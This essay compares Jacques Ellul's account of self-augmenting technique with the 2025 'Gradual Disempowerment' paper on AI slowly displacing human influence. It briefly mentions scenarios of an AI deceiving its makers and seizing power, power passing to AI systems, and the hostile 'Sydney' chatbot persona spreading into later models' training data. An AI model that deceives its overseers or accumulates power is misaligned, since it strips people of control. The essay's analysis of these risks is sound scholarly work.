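# Jacques Ellul's Self-Augmenting Technique and the Gradual Disempowerment Argument Compared

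## The two arguments and their authors

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist, historian of law and lay theologian who spent most of his career at the University of Bordeaux. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, he argued that efficient methods spread and multiply through every part of modern life, and that nobody chooses the result.

Gradual disempowerment is a much newer idea about artificial intelligence (AI). In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term for a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states that happens as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. They expect competition to drive the process, since organisations that keep people in work that AI does better will fall behind those that switch to AI.

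Both arguments describe an outcome that no one intends. How similar they are beyond that depends on the mechanisms each relies on.

### Ellul and his book

Ellul grew up poor in Bordeaux, with a father who was often out of work. He read Karl Marx in 1930, while studying the history of law, and felt he finally understood why his family was destitute. He later rejected communism, but according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, a retrospective essay on the book, Marx remained the main influence on his sociology. He turned to Protestant Christianity in the same years for questions about life, death and love, which Marx had not helped him answer. The Vichy government dismissed him from his teaching post in 1940, after he warned students not to go home to German-held Alsace. He spent the rest of the war farming, and helped Jewish families and resistance fighters reach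 safety. He taught the history and sociology of institutions at Bordeaux from 1944 until he retired in 1980.

He also sat on the Bordeaux city council for less than a year, and came away convinced that elected politicians can do little against a bureaucracy. That experience seems to have shaped his low opinion of political control over technology, which he stated most fully later, in *The Political Illusion* (1965). Marx's influence is clearer, since Ellul explained social change more by material and institutional conditions than by ideas. But he thought that what he called technique had replaced capital as the central fact of modern society.

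The French title, *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, means roughly "technique, or the stake of the century". Few people in France took notice. John Wilkinson, who translated the book into English, later said he could find only one review of the original, in the London *Times*. Wilkinson had heard of the book from the novelist Aldous Huxley, then his colleague at the University of California, who expected it to rank among the century's best works of social criticism. The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, in Santa Barbara, arranged the translation. In March 1962 the center also hosted a week-long conference on technology, sponsored by the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Ellul did not attend, but sent an essay summarising the book, and the participants argued over it.

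The sociologist Robert Merton, of Columbia University, wrote the introduction to the 1964 edition. He described a civilization devoted to "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends". Merton accepted Ellul's view that this was an impersonal process and not the work of scheming corporations or governments. The book later had more influence in the United States than anywhere else.

### What Ellul meant by technique

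The English title is a little misleading because it suggests a book about technology. In a note to the reader, Ellul warned that technique does not mean machines or any one procedure for reaching an end. He defined it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at" that, in every human activity, have "absolute efficiency" for their stage of development. "Absolute" efficiency is therefore only the best that anyone can manage at the time, and a better method can later replace an existing one.

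An insurance office shows the difference between technique and machinery. Suppose each clerk handles a claim from beginning to end, in whatever way the clerk has learned. A new manager times the work, splits it into five steps, gives each step to a different clerk, and introduces one standard form. The office now settles twice as many claims with the same desks and typewriters. In Ellul's sense, it has undergone a technical revolution, because the work is now organized by calculation instead of habit. Machines are one part of technique, though Ellul thought they were a revealing part and called the machine "the ideal toward which technique strives".

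Efficiency is the amount of a specified result that a method yields from a given input, so it cannot be measured until someone specifies the result. The manager in the example counted settled claims, but if the manager had counted fair settlements, the old arrangement might have been more efficient. The New Atlantis makes a similar point with standardized testing in American schools, an example that is not Ellul's own. Once the tests are in place, everyone involved works on raising scores and loses sight of the purposes of education. The need to choose a result illustrates Ellul's definition but is also a weakness in it. He often wrote as if every situation had one most efficient method, but a method can be called most efficient only after people have decided what to count.

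Critics also objected that the concept of technique was too broad. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, made this complaint at the Santa Barbara conference, and it was a fair one. If every deliberately improved method counts as technique, then Ellul's statement that technique dominates every field is close to true by definition. Commentators have disputed ever since whether the "totality" he described exists in any meaningful sense. His more specific claims do not depend on whether all methods form a single whole. For example, one can still look for cases in which efficient methods displaced others without anyone deciding that they should.

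Those claims concern modern technique only. People have always had methods, and Ellul traced them from early societies through Greece and Rome to the Industrial Revolution. He held that technique came to dominate in the nineteenth century because five conditions came together:

- a stock of scientific knowledge that had built up over centuries
- a growing population
- an economy both stable and adaptable
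- a clear intention, across the whole of society, to exploit technical possibilities
- what he called social plasticity, meaning that people had become willing to give up old taboos and the authority of traditional groups

The last of these was perhaps the most important to him, and he recognised that it was partly circular. As families and villages weakened, workers became available for factories, which Europeans then exported, weakening families and villages elsewhere.

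Ellul gave modern technique seven characteristics:

- Rationality: people replace habit and spontaneous judgment with systems and standards.
- Artificiality: people subordinate the natural world to a made one, and often destroy it.
- Automatism: the most efficient method wins adoption without a real human choice.
- Self-augmentation: technique grows out of earlier technique, through combination and through the problems it creates.
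- Monism, or wholeness: all techniques share one basic character, whatever their use, so that no one can keep the good uses and discard the bad.
- Universalism: techniques, and the technicians who apply them, spread to every part of the world.
- Autonomy: technique follows its own rules, and politics, economics and morality do not govern it.

Ellul passed quickly over rationality and artificiality because, he said, other scholars had dealt with them. Of the five remaining characteristics of technique, automatism, self-augmentation and autonomy are the most distinctive and matter most for a comparison with the AI argument.

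Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous has also drawn the most criticism. He wrote that technique "tolerates no judgment from without", which, taken literally, gives a collection of methods a will of its own. Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar of literature who agreed with much of Ellul's conference essay, said that Ellul had made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". On a more modest reading, Ellul did not deny that people operate machines, build roads and print newspapers, or that they govern particular techniques in doing so, but he argued that they adapt to the demands of those techniques and that no one governs the whole. His example was automation in industry and the armed forces, where he said the technical possibility came first and supplied the impetus, and the economic, political and moral reasons followed. Historical evidence can count for or against this claim about the order of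 events.

### The 2025 paper

Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research, contributed equally to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann, of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Kulveit's group; Deger Turan, of the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus; and David Krueger and David Duvenaud, who work at Canadian universities. The paper appeared in January 2025. A shorter version followed in July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, under the blunter title "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

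Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt either with people who misuse AI, to make a biological weapon for instance, or with an AI system that deceives its makers and then seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues leave both possibilities aside. Their argument rests on six claims, which in plain words run as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems at present give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
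2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human work and thought in order to run.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
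5. The systems affect one another, so that trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. A company can turn wealth into political influence, for instance, and the influence into more wealth.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the word "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. AI researchers usually apply the word to a single AI model, but the paper deliberately extends it to whole economies and states. It claims only that some alignment exists and that AI could remove what maintains it, not that present societies are just or satisfy everyone. Much of the argument depends on the alignment that comes from a system's need for people, which the paper calls implicit alignment. This is also why the paper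 argues that making each AI system do as its designers intend would not be enough. Every AI system in every firm and ministry could follow its instructions while society as a whole moved away from human interests.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence. Wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, but people may still live comfortably on investments, government payments or a universal basic income. Economic growth is high, crime may be low, and elections continue, though officials rely on AI to draft and explain the laws. On culture, the paper draws a parallel with many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence in the states around them. It calls even this comfortable version an enormous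 loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to ends it chose. Readers who care about living standards but little about who is in charge may disagree.

Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop supplying goods that only people require. Under the same heading, *Gradual Disempowerment* also compares future humans to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Cattle that are fed and housed have their basic needs met, so by the paper's own definition the comparison better fits an extreme case of relative disempowerment. The distinction is still worth keeping, because evidence that human influence will fall does not by itself show that people will go hungry.

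"Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025, does not cite Ellul. It does cite Marshall McLuhan, another well-known writer on technology from the same period, and it discusses several recent works that come near to Ellul's themes. One is a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Another is a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states, from which it quotes a sentence Ellul could have written: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". One or more of the paper's six authors may well have read Ellul, but the only documented connection between the two works is the resemblance between their arguments.

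They also disagree about whether people have already lost control. Ellul believed that technique already dominated the economy and the state in 1954. Kulveit and colleagues believe that those same systems still serve people fairly well seventy years later, and that AI is dangerous because it may make people unnecessary, which no earlier technology did. If Ellul was right, Kulveit and colleagues are too optimistic about the present. If they are right, he announced the loss of control much too early. His mistake could then weaken the newer argument too, but only if it lies in a mechanism that both arguments use and AI doesn't change the conditions under which that mechanism failed. This raises the questions of which mechanisms are really the same, and what follows for the argument about AI if Ellul was wrong about some of them.

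## How the most efficient method is adopted without a decision

Ellul uses "automatism" to mean the adoption of the most efficient method without a real choice. Of all his mechanisms, it is the closest to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues rely on, and also the one he overstated most.

Ellul started from "the one best way", a slogan of the American efficiency engineers who timed factory work in the early twentieth century. In a passage reprinted as *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)*, he wrote that once people have measured everything and one method is plainly more efficient than its rivals, "the technical movement becomes self-directing". In his view, people then no more choose between two technical methods than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3. Similarly, he wrote that an operation surgeons could not perform before, and now can, "is not an object of choice.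 It simply is."

The surgical example is weaker than the arithmetic one because patients refuse operations and surgeons disagree about when one is worth the risk. But once an operation exists, a doctor who doesn't operate is withholding a treatment and needs a reason, whereas before, the doctor was doing all that anyone could. Nobody decided on this change, and it puts pressure on both doctor and patient, though it leaves them a choice.

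Automatism also covers the contest between techniques and non-technical methods, such as those based on custom, tact or personal gifts. Ellul thought that techniques eliminate these methods, and his example was politics. People had long regarded politics as an art that depended on the talent of individual statesmen. Lenin, in Ellul's account, turned it into a technique. A mediocre politician could use it to hold to a coherent line, avoid disasters, and get better results with fewer resources than opponents who improvised. The opponents then had to find a technique of their own or lose.

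Lenin's opponents had reason to adopt his method if they wanted to survive, even if they neither admired it nor thought it was the best one. The comparison with arithmetic, by contrast, applies only to people who have seen the results and accept them. Ellul therefore explained the victory of efficient methods in two ways without distinguishing them. People adopt a method because they calculate that it is more efficient, or because they would be defeated without it.

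### The argument in steps

Ellul never set out his reasoning formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People can rank the methods available for a task by their efficiency.
2. The ranking is objective, so it comes out the same whoever draws it up.
3. Anyone who ignores the ranking loses to those who follow it.
4. So nobody has a real choice of method.

The conclusion more or less follows if a choice between success and ruin does not count as a real choice. But each premise needs a qualification that Ellul left out or mentioned only briefly.

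### Efficient at what?

As the insurance office example showed, nobody can rank methods by efficiency without first naming a result. Ellul partly conceded this. His sentence ruling out any choice between technical and non-technical means begins "If a desired result is stipulated". That condition is a significant concession, because someone has to stipulate the result.

Ellul also noticed that people sometimes abandon a method that has worked very well. Manufacturers had concentrated production in enormous plants, and some later tried to spread it out again. Ellul thought they had judged the results by a different measure and found the big plants less efficient. This may well be true of the manufacturers, but it fails as a general explanation, because almost any decision is the efficient one by some measure. If any measure counts, the claim that people always pick the efficient method does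 not predict what they will pick.

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, developed this kind of objection much further. In *Subversive Rationalization*, Feenberg (1992) names Ellul among the thinkers he is answering and draws on sociologists' studies of how particular machines got their form. He argues that engineers usually have several workable solutions to a problem, so interested groups, rather than technical criteria, make the final choice. People also often redefine the problem while solving it.

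His example is the early bicycle. One design had a high front wheel, which made it fast but unstable, and appealed to sportsmen. Another had two wheels of equal size, which made it safer but less exciting, and suited people who wanted transport. The two shared the market for years before the safer design won. The high-wheeler was a good solution to a different problem, but it now looks like a clumsy first attempt at the modern bicycle because the safer design benefited from all the later improvements.

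In a harsher case, boiler explosions on American river steamboats killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when regulation was first proposed, and 1852, when the government finally acted. Passenger numbers kept growing, which the owners took as a sign that the public accepted the risk. Once the law required safer boilers, accidents fell dramatically. Feenberg argues that a law would hardly have been necessary if technical considerations alone had determined the design. He adds that thick walls then became part of what a boiler was, so people stopped weighing the cost of safety against the savings from thinner walls.

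The same reasoning qualifies the premise that rankings are objective. Ellul is right that once people agree on a result and how to measure it, the ranking does not depend on anyone's taste. But the measure can take a particular social arrangement for granted. According to Feenberg, the assembly line raises output partly by setting the pace of work for employees who have no direct interest in how much they produce. In an economy of workers' cooperatives, whose members disciplined themselves, the assembly line might not look like an advance.

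In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and concludes that there are more workable technological paths than people tend to assume. The post leaves open how much these cases reveal about modern conditions, the only ones Ellul's claim covers.

*Autonomous Technology*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), observed that critics often refute things Ellul did not say. Ellul accepted that governments and companies select some techniques and neglect others, but he held that these selections are insignificant beside the whole body of techniques, which keeps growing whatever they choose. On this view, it hardly matters which bicycle won, and the owners who fitted safer boilers were simply adopting a better technique.

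One of Feenberg's own examples helps Ellul here. Factory owners in nineteenth-century England insisted that industry could not manage without child labour and the long working day, and a member of parliament called regulation "a false principle of humanity". The reformers won, and industry carried on. Feenberg concludes that technology adapts to social demands. But he also reports that factory work became more intense afterwards, and that children who had been to school entered the labour market with more skill and discipline. Designers of machinery soon came to assume that workers had both. A defender of Ellul could fairly reply that the reform supplied technique with better workers.

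This defence is so general that every outcome counts as more technique, including outcomes that differ by thousands of deaths.

The best reply open to Ellul is that rivalry sets the goals. He thought that modern people care above all about yield. If rivalry forces companies to aim at profit and states to aim at power, they have little choice about which result to pursue, and perhaps only a few methods will achieve it well enough. But then efficiency alone no longer determines the method, because rivalry has to fix the goal first, and the whole argument depends on the premise that those who hold back lose.

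Kulveit and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because they do not need a single scale of efficiency. They identify what matters to competition in each area: market position for companies, relative power for states, and the ability to spread for ideas and customs. In one of their examples, the result depends on the choice of measure. People already use AI widely to produce stories and pictures because it is cheap and can tailor its output to each person, although its work does not always match that of the best human artists. A ranking by quality alone would have put some of those artists first.

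### What happens to those who refuse

There is good evidence that rivalry speeds up the adoption of new methods. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of states over the past two hundred years, finds that they adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few countries, because international competition is then stronger. Governments promote new technology partly because they fear attack or coercion by others. This fits Ellul's account of Lenin's opponents well, but it fits the arithmetic less well, since the adoption of a method that won simply by being better would not depend on the balance of power.

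Refusal can also last a long time. Winner mentions nineteenth-century China, where people actively opposed modern technology. In such cases, he writes, development could begin only after a colonial power overcame the resistance or an internal upheaval brought people with other views to power. An Ellulian can count these cases as defeats for those who refused technology, but it took armies and revolutionaries to defeat them.

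Ellul himself reported some of the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with automatism. Companies sometimes bought the patents on new machines but never used the machines, because inventors were producing new ones faster than companies could recover the cost of the old ones, and the improved models were more expensive. Yet he treated this as proof of automatism rather than an exception to it.

Ellul drew on communist writers and the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who had accused capitalism of holding back technical progress. He found it revealing that these critics assumed a better machine should replace a worse one immediately and condemned any system that got in the way. He also believed that the obstruction could not last, because technique would eventually bring down capitalism.

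Neither point saves the claim. The critics' indignation shows that many people believed in a norm of constant technical improvement, but the companies broke that norm when it suited them. The fall of capitalism was a forecast, which cannot serve as evidence before it comes true. This defense also leaves no way for the shelved patents to count against Ellul. If companies install a new machine, he can call the adoption automatic, and if they shelve it, he can treat their resistance as a sign of how strong the pressure is.

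The simpler reading is that managers compared two machines, saw that the one that was better at making goods would be worse for profits, and rejected it. They could do so safely because a patent lets its owner forbid everyone else to use the invention, so no rival could build the machine and undercut them. The premise that refusal leads to defeat therefore holds only if rivals are free to use the better method and the method is better at whatever decides who survives. The steamboat law worked by removing the first condition in another way. It bound all the owners, so none could gain an advantage by keeping a cheap and dangerous boiler.

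Kulveit and colleagues state the premise more carefully than Ellul did. They write that companies that insist on strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage, and that those who resist the pressure to replace people will "eventually" give way to those who do not. How long that takes depends on the size of the advantage and the strength of the competition. Their wording allows for protected markets and long delays, but not for a large and permanent group that resists successfully. Shelved patents show how such a group could exist if law or monopoly kept rivals from using the better method.

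### Three meanings of "no one chooses"

Both arguments say that people lose control without anyone having chosen it. That could mean any of the following:

- An unplanned outcome: people make their own decisions, and the decisions add up to something nobody decided on. Drivers who all leave home at eight produce a traffic jam.
- A penalised choice: people can decide otherwise, but they lose if they do. A newspaper can keep its typesetters after its rivals have switched to computers, and it will probably close.
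- Mere registration: people only read off a result, as a thermostat reads off the temperature, and what looks like a decision is a reflex.

Ellul claimed that people merely register which method is most efficient. He called the human being "a device for recording effects and results" and added that a machine could do the same job. But his argument supports only the weaker claim that people can choose a less efficient method and are penalised for it. He described the individual facing technique as being in a dilemma. People can keep to traditional or moral means and be defeated, or they can accept technique and win but lose their freedom. A device that only records results could not face this dilemma, because it makes no choices. A farmer who keeps horses out of conviction, for example, has made a choice even if he goes bankrupt as a result.

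Ellul's foreword to the American edition is also hard to reconcile with mere registration. Winner quotes its warning that events will follow the course the book describes "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". The warning only makes sense if people can do more than record what happens. Winner takes Ellul and similar critics to mean that people have given up a freedom they could in principle still use. If so, mere registration is a habit, and Ellul exaggerates when he presents it as a fact about human beings.

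Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment can come from individuals and institutions "following their local incentives", without a scheme or a power grab by AI systems. Their present-day examples are AI companies that oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits, states that compete in AI research, and people who want to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI. People in the last group could give up AI companions without losing out to competitors, but their preference can still contribute to an outcome they never wanted.

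*Gradual Disempowerment* has a different use for the idea that less efficient choices are penalised. It needs the idea to explain why people who see what is happening might still fail to stop it. It cites Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition constrain what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a while to make uncompetitive decisions. Its case would be weaker if people could only record results, because it argues that they can still intervene, and the interventions it proposes would then be pointless.

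AI could make Ellul's exaggeration more accurate in one respect. He belittled the human role when he wrote that a machine could perform the selection, since a person still had to compare the methods and give the order. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers to AI systems. A manager who approves recommendations that come too quickly and are too complex to check would be close to Ellul's recording device. Even then, the owners would have decided to delegate, and somebody would have set the system's goal.

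### A reality independent of individuals

The two works also differ over what kind of cause produces the outcome. In the 1964 foreword, Ellul said he believed in "a collective reality, which is independent of the individuals". He saw social life as more than the sum of what individuals do. Winner traces the idea to Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, though Ellul did not name him there. Durkheim treated the suicide rate as a fact about a society, and held that such facts have their causes in earlier social facts rather than in individual minds. Ellul approached technical progress in much the same way.

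Ellul did not deny that individuals act or that they have some inner freedom. He said that their freedom is not visible at the most general level of analysis, and that their acts and ideas do not "here and now" influence social, political or economic mechanisms. The first claim is plausible, since nobody can pick out one driver's decision in a graph of the year's traffic, but the second does not follow from it. Winner raises a similar doubt when he asks whether Ellul had assumed the insignificance of human beings before he claimed to discover it. In Ellul's defence, Winner also points out that sociologists in general study society as a thing in itself, so Ellul was following a long tradition.

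Reason's review of *The Technological Society* took Walter Ong's complaint further, arguing that the thesis depends on "the personification of technique" and calling technique Ellul's personal demon. Ellul later tried to rule out this reading. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) warned against treating technologies as if they were human and against imagining that they will develop without limit. He also insisted that the vast structure he described "is not alive in any way" and cannot run without trained and responsible people who will not strike or commit sabotage. He had earlier compared people to recording devices, so this concedes a lot. If the structure depends on workers who could stop it, they have some power over it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of dependence.

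"Gradual Disempowerment" takes the opposite approach to Durkheim's, explaining the large outcome by the reasons companies, officials and consumers have for what they do. This has the practical advantage of showing what would have to change. If a company replaces its staff because AI costs less, a tax that made AI more expensive might alter the decision. Ellul's appeal to a collective reality doesn't identify a comparable place to intervene.

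However, the contrast is only partial. Kulveit and colleagues describe cultural ideas and practices as variants that compete and spread, sometimes at the expense of the people who hold them. They also imagine states that pursue their own survival with little regard for citizens. But these descriptions can still be restated as claims about what particular people and AI systems do, and so can most of what Ellul said. "Independent of the individuals" then means that no individual can change the situation alone. One company that refuses a new method has almost no effect on its industry, even though the industry is made up entirely of companies.

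Restating Ellul's argument in terms of incentives would lose part of it. He thought people had become so convinced of the superiority of technique that they no longer wanted anything else. Incentives explain why someone adopts a method despite disliking it, but they explain much less about how a whole society came to like it.

### Who profits

A common objection to Ellul is that blaming technique hides the people who benefit from it. Feenberg makes this objection in terms of hegemony, which he defines as domination so deeply rooted in social life that it seems natural to the people it dominates. In his view, modern technology is destructive because it developed to suit entrepreneurs, who could concentrate on production and profit and ignore everything else. Critics should therefore hold that form of power to account rather than technology as such. Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology*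 makes the same charge against elites whose authority rests on their technical mastery. Winner's *Do Artifacts have Politics?* describes a similar standard maxim, that the social or economic system around a technology matters, not the technology itself. He considers it a useful corrective for people who write about the effects of computers without asking who built them and why.

If this is a charge of concealment, it is unfair to Ellul. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026), a study of Ellul's sociology, shows that he said plainly who gained. The bourgeoisie promoted technique in the nineteenth century because it made money, and the state promoted it because it increased state power. As a result, workers, many of whom had lost their place on the land, endured twelve-hour days and terrible living conditions. Ellul disagreed with Marx about the remedy. Marx thought the fault lay with the masters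 of the economy and the state, and that the same industrial structure could serve everyone once workers controlled it. Ellul thought new masters would face the same technical demands, and he regarded the differences between the United States and the Soviet Union as superficial.

But Ellul's own history counts against automatism. If factory owners adopted machines because they were profitable, then adoption depended on who had the power to decide and what they wanted. Others with different aims might have adopted different machines, as the steamboat passengers' elected representatives eventually did.

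Kulveit and colleagues are open to a similar objection, since an account of incentives can also make particular decisions look like nobody's fault. They do mention beneficiaries, including the tobacco companies that spent decades using money to influence governments and public attitudes. They also acknowledge that much of the debate is about AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and say that power might instead pass to the AI systems themselves. Whether it is enough to blame the beneficiaries depends on whether they could stop and keep their position. The owner of a shelved patent could, but a company whose competitors can all buy the same AI systems probably could not, although its shareholders may profit greatly in the meantime.

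## How technique grows out of earlier technique

Competitive selection can only spread methods that already exist, and neither it nor automatism explains how people found those methods. Ellul explained their discovery by self-augmentation. His later book, *The Technological System*, still treats self-augmentation and automatism in separate chapters.

The distinction matters for the AI argument because either mechanism can fail without the other. Engineers may invent a machine that no company installs, as happened with the shelved patents. Invention may also slow while companies keep adopting existing technology, sometimes for decades.

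### Where Ellul thought new methods come from

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul began with small, anonymous improvements. He thought nearly everyone in a modern society believes in technical progress and tries to contribute to it at work. Suppose one workshop finds a harder alloy for its cutting tools and a supplier makes a better bearing. Lathes now run faster without anyone having invented a new one. Such changes add up until a larger advance is easy to make, and whoever takes the last step gets the credit. Ellul concluded that individual genius matters much less than it did in Newton's day, because once the conditions are in place, almost anyone who works on the problem will solve it.

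If that is right, people in different places should often make the same discovery at about the same time. Ellul's example was atomic research, which he said had reached nearly the same point in several countries by 1939. This is partly true. German chemists split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938, and within months physicists in Paris and New York had shown that the process releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction conceivable. But these physicists already knew of the German result, so only the follow-up work was simultaneous. Only the United States, with British and Canadian help, had a bomb by 1945, after spending about two billion dollars. Shared knowledge made the next discovery likely in several places at once, but governments still had to decide whether to pay for building a bomb.

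Ellul also thought that techniques grow by moving between fields. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine practical. Operations research, the use of mathematics to plan complicated activities, involves no machine but also spread from one field to another. Scientists developed it during the Second World War for military questions, such as how large a convoy of ships should be, and were not trying to improve factories. Companies later used the same methods to plan production and manage stocks.

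Finally, techniques create problems that seem to call for more technique. Ellul described how Americans had begun to grind up kitchen waste in the sink and wash it into the sewers. The waste polluted rivers, because the bacteria that break it down use up the oxygen in the water. Towns that drew drinking water from those rivers then had to treat it more thoroughly, and engineers had to look for ways to put the oxygen back.

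A polluted river does not by itself require a treatment plant, because people could also stop grinding their waste. New York City banned the grinders in most of its districts for many years, until 1997, to protect its sewers. Ellul might have called the ban an administrative technique, but it removed a machine without adding another. I suspect treatment plants are the more common answer because they let everyone keep a convenience that a ban would take away.

 

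### The two laws

Ellul summed up self-augmentation in two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization. The second is that it tends to follow a geometric progression, which multiplies by a constant factor (1, 2, 4, 8), rather than an arithmetic one, which adds a constant amount (1, 2, 3, 4).

The argument that technical progress is irreversible rests on how techniques depend on one another. A country that gave up electricity would also have to give up refrigeration, and then most of the ways its cities get food. Ellul therefore expected techniques to disappear only when a whole society collapses. A technique does become harder to give up as other techniques come to depend on it, but that doesn't mean nobody ever will, especially when little else depends on it. Some countries have abandoned techniques they once used.

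The law of geometric progression rests on techniques combining to make new ones. If any two can combine, *n* techniques offer *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten techniques give 45 pairs and twenty give 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of pairs. This arithmetic implies even faster growth than the law states. If people started with 100 techniques, tried every new pair each year, and got a useful new technique from only one pair in a hundred, they would have about 2,000 techniques after five years and about 2 million after seven, which is unlike anything in the history of technology.

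In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) based a model of economic growth on this kind of combination. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to process an abundance of them into usable form. That processing includes building prototypes, running trials and finding out why they failed.

Suppose the same society with 100 techniques can test only 500 pairs a year. If one test in a hundred succeeds, it gains five techniques a year and has 600 after a century, which is the arithmetic progression Ellul ruled out. If it can instead run five tests a year for each technique it has, the stock grows by 5% a year and passes 13,000 in a century. In both cases there are far more untried pairs than the society can test, so the number of pairs does not affect the growth rate. Ellul's law holds only as long as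 the capacity to test keeps up with the stock of techniques, and combination alone does not guarantee that.

### Who does the testing

On capacity, Ellul reported that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. That rate seems too high. Fifteen doublings multiply a number by 32,768, so if the world had a million technicians in the early 1950s, it would have had about thirty around 1800, and if it had ten million, about 300. The École polytechnique, the engineering school that France founded in 1794, enrolled more than 300 students in its first year.

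The figure is therefore almost certainly too high for the whole period, though the growth may still have been geometric. Doubling every fifteen years would have multiplied the number of technicians by about a thousand, which is easier to believe. Either way, such growth has to end. If ten million technicians had kept doubling every decade from 1954, there would have been well over a billion by 2024. Governments and companies also had to pay for the schools and the salaries, so technique did not train these people by itself.

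Each researcher has also come to contribute less to growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. Across the industries, products and firms they examined, the number of researchers rose substantially while their productivity fell sharply. In their best-known example, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, keeping up the pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

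Chips are in one way an excellent example for Ellul, because their density grew geometrically for decades. But the industry kept up that pace by employing far more researchers. Growth would have slowed to a small fraction of its earlier rate if the number of researchers had stayed the same while their productivity fell as it did. "Self-augmentation" is a misleading name for a process that needs so much additional labour from outside.

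### Loops in the 2025 argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about selection and much less about how AI becomes good enough to replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The point is fair, but how much it matters depends on when progress stops. Competition would do little to push people out if progress stopped while they were still better at most work, but if it stopped after AI had become better at most jobs, competition could still push them out using the systems already on sale.

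A few of the loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe come close to self-augmentation. The closest is in culture, where AI-generated material enters the data that companies use to train later models. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the pattern entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. An earlier product of the technology became raw material for a later one without anyone planning it, much as in Ellul's account.

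Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to generate and test cultural variants, such as stories, slogans and political narratives, much faster than people can. This matters for Weitzman's limit because testing was the scarce resource in his model. An advertiser can already show two versions of a message to different users and keep the one that gets more clicks. With AI, it could try thousands of versions.

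*Gradual Disempowerment* gives an example from government that resembles the kitchen-waste story. Officials may adopt AI systems whose decisions are too complex for people to review, and any review may then depend on more AI. In both cases, a technique creates a problem whose obvious remedy is more of the same technique.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes anticipatory disinvestment, which is a looser match for Ellul's claim. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes AI more necessary. This self-reinforcing loop produces no new methods but makes the existing one harder to refuse, so it belongs with selection. The same is true of the loop in which companies turn wealth into political influence and back into wealth.

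### AI that does research

The closest present-day counterpart to self-augmentation is AI that helps develop better AI. It could remove the limit that Ellul's technicians faced, because a human researcher takes decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy an AI that does research for the price of the computing power.

AI companies have begun to publish figures on AI's role in developing AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed that laboratories report how much of their AI research AI performs. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude leads 26% of the work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The figure depends heavily on what counts as leading, and Anthropic both chose the definition and did the counting.

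*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for an employee, were working six hours for every hour worked by staff. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), puts the ratio at 19 to 1 in the research organisation. It adds that engineers were each submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025, and that colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human code. An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, but these are still large changes for less than a year.

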